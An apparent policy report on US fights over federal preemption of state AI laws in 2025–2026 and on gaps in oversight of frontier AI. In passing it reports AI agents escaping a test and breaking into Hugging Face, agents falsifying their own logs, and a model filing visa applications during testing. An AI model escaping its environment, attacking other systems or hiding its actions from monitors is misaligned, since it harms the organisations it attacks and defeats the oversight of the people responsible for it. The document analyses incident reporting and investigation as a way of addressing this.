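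Two Supreme Court cases about pork show how much a federal statute matters in a challenge to a state law. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs too weak to walk. In 2012 the Court blocked that ban for slaughterhouses, because a federal meat inspection law bars states from adding their own requirements. In 2023 it let California ban pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the producers were in other states. The challengers in 2023 had no federal statute to rely on and argued only that the ban burdened interstate commerce. Government lawyers challenging California's SB 53 would start from a similarly weak position.

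The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took a different approach in July 2026, when it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, federal regulation would implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only explains how an agency reads existing law, so a judge could consider the FTC's view but would not have to follow it.

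### What the order achieved

The order's clearest apparent success was in Colorado. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI Act. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The lawsuits may have led Colorado to weaken its original act sooner, but it would probably have done so anyway. Polis had doubted the act since he signed it in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once.

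In Utah, the White House put pressure on its own party. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored the bill that combined child-protection plans with safety rules for frontier developers. The White House called the bill unfixable, and it did not become law. This is better evidence of White House influence than the Colorado case, although many state bills fail without White House opposition.

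States led by Democrats mostly kept legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois and California passed more AI safety laws in 2026. The order may therefore have deterred the states most friendly to the president but had little effect on those with the strictest rules.

### A trade: federal rules for fewer state ones

The 99–1 vote had shown that preemption without federal rules would struggle to pass. Bullock predicted in November 2025 that Republicans would have to offer substantive AI policy to win the seven Democratic senators they then needed. Even Blackburn, who had led the effort to remove the moratorium, wanted a single federal rulebook. In December 2025, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2025) contrasted such a rulebook with "AI amnesty", her term for preemption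 that doesn't hold companies accountable.

In the House, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. Trahan wrote that she was persuaded by Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

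The Great American AI Act, a draft released in early June, would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It would also have created a federal licensing system for independent auditors. In return, it would have preempted for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

People immediately disagreed about how many state laws the draft would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override state frontier laws such as the one Illinois had just passed. That is hard to reconcile with the text, in which "development" included testing a model before release and deciding whether it was safe enough. Bullock thought the clause would displace the three frontier laws and much else, including parts of a Texas AI law and Colorado's new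 replacement act.

Courts often consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that claims to be human. The law covers a finished product, but if a company can comply only by retraining its model, a judge might decide that the law regulates development. Bullock therefore thought many child-safety laws were at risk, along with laws states had not yet written. He called the federal half of the draft the best anyone had proposed, but judged the draft as a whole to be worse than nothing.

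Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave nothing in return. The complaint about a ceiling was fair for the three years the clause would last, but the draft did offer audits in return. Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) shows that Trahan was already open to revisions five days after the release.

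The revised version, the FRONTIER Act, appeared in late July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would leave in place generally applicable laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules on their own use of AI. Its federal rules resemble those in the June draft, but it would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

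The word "new" could leave it unclear which laws the bill covers. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets, but a lawyer for California could argue that SB 53, in force since January 2026, isn't new. Congress could remove the doubt by naming the three laws in the bill itself.

### Drafts from the Senate and from Anthropic

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that relied on two Senate aides and two other people close to the talks. The bill would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision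 in federal court.

The bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published its text by September 14, so nobody outside the talks could tell which laws. The senators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

Anthropic then circulated its own draft, which Politico published on October 16. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would preempt state frontier laws but leave child-safety laws in place. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Federal officials could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would not have to defer to them or to the independent evaluators. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise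 it.

### Two proposals for a floor

On November 19, two weeks after the midterm elections, House members released two proposals that would let states go further than Congress. Trahan published a new outline calling for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and provide emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

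| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What it would put in their place |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific laws, for ten years | Nothing |
| Senate moratorium, mid-2025 | Similar laws, for five years, in states that took new broadband money | Nothing |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None by itself | Lawsuits and funding pressure, plus a request for a federal law |
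| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Much the same, plus emergency suspension of models |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the scope unpublished | A duty of care and power to block a release |
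| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only those less protective than the federal rules | A revised FRONTIER Act |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | None that are stronger | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside review, emergency authority |

It may be hard to tell which of two laws is more protective. Suppose a federal law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and a state allows 15 days but requires reports on many more kinds of incident. If a court compared the laws as a whole, the result would be hard to predict. If it compared them provision by provision, the developer would have to follow parts of both. Congress could let an agency decide, but an agency run by opponents of state regulation might find few state laws more protective.

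### Who wants preemption, and on what terms

The White House has consistently wanted a single national standard with few duties. Its legislative framework of March 2026 called for a "minimally burdensome" one. After Mythos, the administration became much more willing to control AI models itself, but no friendlier to state rules. In June it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to the model Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public.

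AI companies have disagreed with each other and changed their positions. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI bills. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium as too blunt. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favored a national framework. In September 2026, OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory rules in a post about a policy window for AI safety.

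Anthropic's October draft is weaker than the strictest state law. It would let evaluators certify themselves, while Illinois requires auditors with expertise and no financial conflicts. OpenAI's support for the Illinois law suggests it could accept a strict national rule, but a company gives up little by supporting a bill that will probably pass anyway.

State officials of both parties have defended their own authority, as the 2025 letters from governors and attorneys general showed. Maloy made the same case from Congress, saying the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

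Safety and consumer groups mostly object to how much the bills preempt. Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed its preemption, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. In another statement there, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent AI audits, praised the narrower preemption and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the remaining preemption and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

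Free-market groups want Congress to prevent heavy regulation at both levels. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published on the Cato Institute's blog after the midterms, argued that legislators should aim for light regulation because any bill must survive a presidential veto.

Bullock offers a more gradual alternative, based on the history of electricity regulation. Cities regulated electricity first, states took over from 1907, and Congress claimed interstate transmission and wholesale sales in 1935, after courts had blocked the states. If Congress had kept states out early on, federal officials might now be licensing electricians. He therefore wants Congress to preempt narrow categories of AI law as it writes federal rules on the same subjects.

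He also concedes that early state rules can lock a young industry into bad habits before anyone understands the technology. Waiting is riskier for AI than it was for electricity, which took about 40 years to reach half of American homes.

### Testing the causal claim

Accidents didn't cause the campaign for preemption. Its supporters cited the number of state bills, and the laws they complained about most, such as Colorado's, were not responses to accidents. Congress voted on the moratorium a year before the first frontier AI incident that most Americans could have heard of.

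Earlier harms did make broad preemption harder to achieve. Sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots had led to child-safety laws, and later preemption proposals had to exempt those laws.

The federal side of the proposals changed far more, from nothing in 2025 to a power to block models in 2026. The table lists each change alongside what happened shortly before it.

| Change in the proposals | What came shortly before | Likeliest main cause |
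|---|---|---|
| Federal safety rules accompany preemption, June 2026 | Two defeats in Congress, then Mythos | The need for Democratic votes, and Mythos |
| Preemption narrows, July 2026 | Seven weeks of objections to the June draft | The objections |
| A power to suspend models, July 2026 | The government's action against Fable 5 | Possibly that action |
| A duty of care and a power to block releases, September 2026 | The July break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic | Some mix of these |
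| Stronger state laws survive, November 2026 | The midterms | Probably the midterms |

The Mythos product announcement is the best single piece of evidence that an AI event mattered, because Trahan gave it as a reason for joining. But it alarmed people without anyone being harmed, and it counts as a focusing event only on a generous reading of Birkland's definition. Trahan may have had other reasons, such as the chance to shape a major bill while in the minority.

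The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had already written the bill when the Hugging Face break-in gave them a vivid argument for it. They had been rewriting the June draft for weeks, but the timing makes the bill look like a response to the break-in. Its summary is dated July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. When the sponsors announced the bill two days later, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an AI system had broken out "just this week" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

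State laws shaped the federal rules more than any incident did, giving Congress both a model and a reason to act. Bullock found that some of the June draft's transparency provisions copied California's almost word for word. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also dates the draft to within weeks of the Illinois legislature's vote.

The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend models may have been a response to the government's conduct rather than to anything a model did. Bullock's list of the main safety provisions in the June draft doesn't include this power, and the government acted against Fable 5 about a week after that draft appeared. Bullock complained that officials had improvised, without due process for Anthropic. The Act would require written findings, offer the company a hearing and court review, and prevent federal officials from restricting a model on these grounds in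 any other way.

The incidents are most likely to have influenced the Senate talks. In 2025 Cruz had pushed for a moratorium with no federal rules, and by September 2026 he was discussing a duty of care. Several things besides the incidents could explain the change. People close to the talks credited Coxon's resignation, OpenAI had begun lobbying for mandatory rules, and Cruz needed Democratic votes. The July incidents probably made a stronger bill easier for Republicans to support, but no public evidence separates their effect from that of the other factors.

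The election seems to explain Trahan's move from a ceiling to a floor better than the incidents do. Critics had asked for a floor since June, and the break-ins were public by August, but the new outline came only after Democrats won the House. A legislator about to join the majority has less reason to give up state laws in exchange for Republican support. The timing isn't conclusive, though, because Trahan may have needed the autumn to rewrite the bill.

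The incidents' effect on the chances of preemption is harder to judge, because no preemption bill passed before or after them. They seem to have hurt the chances of the simplest form, which would cancel state laws without replacing them. A senator who voted for that in late 2026 would have had to explain cancelling SB 53 after months of news about escaped agents. The incidents also gave new arguments to supporters of federal safety rules, most of whom were willing to accept at least some preemption. So the incidents most likely lowered the already poor odds of a moratorium and raised the odds of a federal law that preempts a narrow set of state rules.

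Aviation and medical devices followed a similar pattern. Accidents there led Congress to pass laws that strengthened federal regulation and displaced some state authority, whereas the AI incidents have so far influenced only bills.

### The position after the midterms

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will expire if it hasn't passed by then. Thune will no longer lead the majority, and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee. Smith expects the patchwork of state and local regulation to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

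The new majority can stop a moratorium by refusing to bring it to a vote. Passing its own bill will be harder because most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Republicans. President Trump can also veto any bill that passes, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

A floor also gives AI companies less reason to support a federal law. They have been willing to discuss federal rules partly because those rules would replace state ones. If states can always add more, a company might prefer to have no federal law at all. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act without offering companies any relief from state laws, but that act required much less of them than an outside audit or a power to block a new model would.

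The FRONTIER Act's narrow preemption might be a workable compromise. Republicans would get one national set of rules on catastrophic risk, and Democrats would get audits and keep state laws on children and consumer protection. Trahan and Obernolte agreed to roughly these terms in July, before Trahan asked for more. Republicans who want preemption also have a reason to settle soon, because New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and states have usually kept more authority when they already had a working program to defend.

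## What does this do to safety oversight of frontier AI?

The preemption fight is about which governments may write rules for frontier AI. Whether anyone outside a company could spot a dangerous model and do something about it depends on five practical tasks:

1. seeing what models do inside the company, before the public can use them;
2. learning of incidents and near misses;
3. testing models independently of their developer;
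4. ordering a correction or stopping a release;
5. employing enough experts to do the other four.

### What California hears from developers

SB 53 gives California regular but limited information about what happens inside AI companies. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. A developer on the quarterly schedule should have sent about three by December 2026.

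But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also requires the office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Secrecy makes sense if a summary describes weaknesses an attacker could use, but it also keeps outsiders from judging the summaries' quality.

The duty to report incidents has produced less. The escapes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 did not trigger the law, according to The Next Web. The emergency office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require a report every time an AI company is involved in a security incident. That principle is reasonable for minor incidents such as a stolen laptop, but it is a poor reason to leave out an attack on another company by hundreds of AI agents.

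A reporting law also depends on the developer noticing that something is wrong. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July break-in days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer with poor monitoring gets more time to report. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were service failures in ordinary use, but escaped agents that falsify their own logs are probably no easier to catch.

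Enforcement has barely begun. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model in breach of its own safety commitments, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Published commitments help oversight because outsiders can compare them with what a company does, as the watchdog did here. But a watchdog can only complain, and the attorney general decides whether to seek a penalty. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on an older law, not SB 53.

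### A federal center that needs permission

The main federal body for testing advanced AI is a center within NIST. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the administration renamed it to match the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's work as guidelines, voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers.

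In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The agreements let it test models before release and assess them afterwards, according to *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (CDO Magazine, 2026). This access is useful, but the agreements are voluntary, so they don't give the center power to delay the release of a model that does badly in testing.

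Several of the evaluations NIST lists for 2026 are of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. The center can test those models without permission because anyone can download their weights, but it needs permission to test unreleased American models, where new dangers are likely to appear first.

The center is also short of money. IFP, a think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million. At $300,000 a year per specialist in pay and overhead, that would employ 50 people and leave nothing for computing. In another paper, IFP recommends at least $84 million a year. Representative Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, and the White House science director has agreed that it would benefit from more resources (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The center remains easy to reorganize because no law establishes it. The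 commerce secretary created it in June 2025 out of the previous administration's AI Safety Institute.

Federal review of new models has been just as unstable. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day in office in January 2025, then signed an order in June 2026 that set up voluntary reviews before release (PPC Land). The White House discussed the framework for these reviews with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but wouldn't publish it (Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it (ARI (2026), *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). Until he does, outsiders can't tell what the reviews require of a model or whether a model can fail them.

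A review before release would also come too late for an accident like the July break-in, which happened during a test.

The export controls imposed on Anthropic in June showed that the government could keep a model off the market. Officials then worked with the company on security before its models returned, Forlini reports. But export controls exist to limit foreigners' access to technology. They set no safety standard for developers and give officials little guidance on when to intervene.

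### Who investigated the July break-in?

| Investigator | Right of access | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | It ran the systems under attack | It couldn't see what had happened inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI | It held the records | It was investigating itself |
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI's invitation | OpenAI set the scope |
| California's attorney general | State law-enforcement powers | He was looking for violations of the law, which may differ from the causes |
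| Members of Congress | Requests for records | They received little |

The outside investigators had the best technical access but the weakest right to it. According to Mission Local, their investigation covered only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine three questions that an air crash investigator would consider essential: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, and how well it had responded.

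No federal agency had a duty to investigate, although officials had seen the need for one to be ready. At a NIST workshop on May 14, two months before the break-in, Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented the administration's plan to build federal capacity for responding to AI incidents. The title of their slides, *AI Incident Management: Sketching the Problem Space*, suggests that the work was still at an early stage.

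NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another set of slides from that workshop, distinguishes between ongoing information sharing, which is meant to help everyone learn, and incident reporting, which formally notifies a government body. OpenAI's blog post about the break-in was information sharing, so the company could have published less. NIST has since published voluntary practices for developers handling incidents during training and evaluation.

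### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives their reports.

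The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to the following ones (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*):

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
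| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires its first audit. Speed is the best argument for voluntary commitments. But an auditor hired on December 31 could spend years on the work because, as Stan points out, the audits have no completion deadline. A company can also choose an undemanding auditor.

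The accord creates no legal duties, but breaking it could have legal consequences. If a company told customers that an independent auditor was checking its models when none was, a state attorney general could argue that the company had deceived them. A preemption law that left general consumer protection laws in place would still allow that argument.

A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. In October it told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their models, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day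 clock* (Stan, 2026).

One of the task force's leaders, a defense official, is building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force's 120-day deadline to settle the government's approach falls in mid-February 2027. Until then, companies know the White House expects reports, but not exactly what to report or what happens if they don't.

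### Four arrangements compared

The table below compares how well four possible arrangements would perform the five tasks. The state column shows the laws of California, New York and Illinois as they will stand in January 2027. The floor and ceiling columns use the same federal rules, roughly those of the FRONTIER Act, and differ only in whether states can add to them. The last column combines a ban on state frontier laws with companies' existing commitments.

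| Task | Differing state laws | Federal floor | Federal ceiling | Preemption with voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing inside the company | Limited: confidential summaries in California, audits in Illinois from 2028 | Fair: audits nationwide, plus anything states add | Fair: audits nationwide | Limited: whatever companies choose to show |
| Learning of incidents | Poor: all three states share one narrow definition | Fair, and states can fill gaps | Fair, but only Congress can fill gaps | Poor: companies decide what to report |
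| Independent testing | Limited: auditors check procedures more than models | Fair, if auditors and the federal center get enough access | The same | Limited: by agreement |
| Correcting or stopping a model | Poor: mainly fines and lawsuits | Good: federal emergency suspension, and states keep their own powers | Good, but only if federal officials are willing to act | Uncertain: export controls and persuasion |
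| Expert staff | Poor: three offices that mainly do other work | Fair, if Congress pays for them | The same | Poor: the federal center at its current size |

In theory, a federal floor does at least as well as a ceiling on every task, because it sets the same federal rules and still lets states add their own. The difference would matter most if the federal rules turned out to contain a mistake. In July 2026, SB 53 did not cover the largest incident to date, though it had seemed a sensible reporting law until then. A state can correct such a gap in its next legislative session, but under a ceiling everyone would have to wait for Congress, which has passed about one in forty of its AI bills.

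The counterargument is that states haven't used this flexibility well so far. All three states define a reportable incident the same way, which makes the freedom to experiment less valuable.

A ceiling would also be easier to pass, since companies would get something in return. An enacted ceiling with audits and the power to suspend models would probably do more for safety than a floor that never passed. That holds only if the federal rules take effect when the state ones end, and if Congress funds enforcement staff.

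Relying on the federal government alone is risky because it has reversed its approach to frontier AI twice since January 2025. If it lost interest again under a federal ceiling on state regulation, no state could take over the work, whereas letting states keep some authority would allow a determined attorney general to act, as California's did in November.

Preemption with only voluntary commitments is the weakest arrangement, because it would rely on companies to oversee themselves and end the state laws that give their commitments some backing. Companies might behave well anyway, since an escaped model is embarrassing and expensive, but OpenAI had the same reasons to be careful in July.

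### Do accidents produce bad rules?

Some people would rather Congress did not write AI rules in response to accidents, because they worry that legislators will guard against the last accident instead of the next one. OpenAI's August proposal to extend SB 53 illustrates this concern because it so closely fits the Hugging Face break-in. Two months later, a model alarmed Washington by filing visa applications. That may not have involved breaching another company's security, so the extended law could well have missed it. A duty to report any unauthorized action outside a test environment would probably cover both incidents.

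Accidents also draw more attention to vivid harms than to severe ones. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that incident databases built from news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few slow or widespread ones. They tried to estimate the number of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025, they found 12 such entries in the AI Incident Database. Six described individual cases, but the estimated total for all 12 was between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Nearly all of that total came from entries without an individual victim whom a legislator could name.

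In this example the vivid cases at least pointed toward a larger problem. A more serious difficulty is that some risks may produce no small accidents first. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the first visible harm might be a catastrophe. Rules based only on past accidents would not cover that risk, but the state frontier laws, which legislators wrote in response to forecasts, address it.

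Haste has been more of a problem for the executive branch than for legislatures. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. The fastest federal responses of 2026, the export controls in June and the task force's order in October, were also among the least clear about what companies had to do.

Fading public interest may do the most damage, because good oversight takes longer to build than alarm lasts. Legislators can pass a reporting duty in a few weeks, but hiring and keeping people who understand the reports requires money every year. California's independent verifiers and auditor registry aren't due until 2028 and 2029, long after the break-in will have left the news.

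### Rules written before the accident

The best reply to these complaints is that without an accident, lawmakers often pass no rule at all. Two California examples unrelated to AI show how quickly an accident can break a deadlock. On June 17, 2026, a fire at a refrigerated food warehouse in Los Angeles left its neighbors with noxious smoke, rats and flies. Governor Newsom signed two bills in response on September 27, 102 days later, despite opposition from business groups and Republican legislators (gHale, 2026, *New CA Safety Laws after Cold Storage Facility Fire*). He also signed a law on storing explosive chemicals after a near-disaster in Garden Grove (Reyes-Velarde, 2026, *California just closed a chemical-safety loophole CalMatters found*).

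These are only two cases, and both are successes. People who live near a smoking warehouse also know at once that they have been harmed, which isn't true of most AI incidents. Still, the same legislature left SB 53's definition of a reportable incident unchanged, even though OpenAI had asked for a broader one. The request came on August 21, with little of the session left, so a bill that was already written might have done better.

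LawAI, a legal research group, argues for preparing early. At an event on the escapes in August 2026, its head of US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, called for mandatory incident reporting, a power to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into companies' internal use of AI, all "in place before the next major incident". In an essay on "radical optionality", LawAI's Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock say governments should build the institutions, legal powers and sources of information they may need, but avoid heavy rules for now. Their main reason is that building this capacity will take years.

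A skeptic could reply that governments tend to use whatever powers they have, and that an emergency power meant for a runaway model could also be used to punish a company that had annoyed the president. That is a good argument for requiring written findings and court review. It is a much weaker argument against a duty to report incidents, because that duty doesn't let officials stop anything.

LawAI has also suggested passing laws early with an "automatability trigger", so that they take effect only once AI tools can do most of the compliance work cheaply, for example by checking a model for no more than $10,000. Legislators could agree on such a law in a calm period, and its start date wouldn't depend on an accident. LawAI acknowledges that a hostile official could delay the law by never declaring that the tools are ready.

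### Borrowing from aviation and nuclear power

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a reporting system modeled on those in industries where a single failure can kill thousands. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't threaten national security. The case might claim, for example, that the model can't help someone without security expertise find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident. If an amateur used the model to break into a test server, the developer would have to report it, even if nobody was hurt.

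| System | What people must report | How fast | Who investigates | Who can order a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Accidents and certain serious incidents | Immediately | National Transportation Safety Board | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Nuclear power | Emergencies and many lesser faults | Usually within hours | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The same commission |
| Ortega's proposal | Any event that weakens a claim in the national security case | Within 24 hours | A government agency with access to the model | The same agency |
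| California's SB 53 | Four narrow situations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No dedicated investigator | Nobody, though the attorney general can seek fines |

Ortega's definition avoids two of the problems with accident-driven rules because it covers near misses automatically and doesn't depend on what went wrong last time. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days but covers only incidents that have already caused serious harm, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

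One weakness of the proposal is that developers would write the claims themselves. A vague claim would be hard to weaken, so it would produce few reports. The agency would need the expertise to reject such claims, and the current federal center might not have enough staff for that. Another weakness is that the system would apply only to models already available to the public, so it might have missed the July break-in too. Ortega notes that developers could in principle also write these cases for internal use, and the events of 2026 are a strong reason to require it.

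Aviation and nuclear power differ on whether one agency should both investigate and regulate. Aviation investigators are independent of the regulator, so they can blame it for approving a bad design. In nuclear power, one commission does both, which requires fewer experts but leaves it judging its own decisions. Very few AI experts work outside the companies, which favors a single agency at first. But if that agency had tested and cleared a model that later escaped, a different body would need to investigate.

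Aviation also has a separate system for near misses. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers and removes their names. A pilot who promptly reports an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty for it. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Such a system could let an engineer report, without first asking the company's lawyers, that an agent had left its test environment.

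Confidential reporting would give regulators more information but leave the public with less. The public would still need a full account of serious incidents, and companies now have good reason not to give one, since California can use OpenAI's disclosures against it in court. Aviation law reduces this problem by keeping the safety board's conclusions about a crash out of lawsuits for damages, while the underlying facts remain available. A similar rule for AI would make it easier for companies to cooperate with investigators while leaving them liable for damages.
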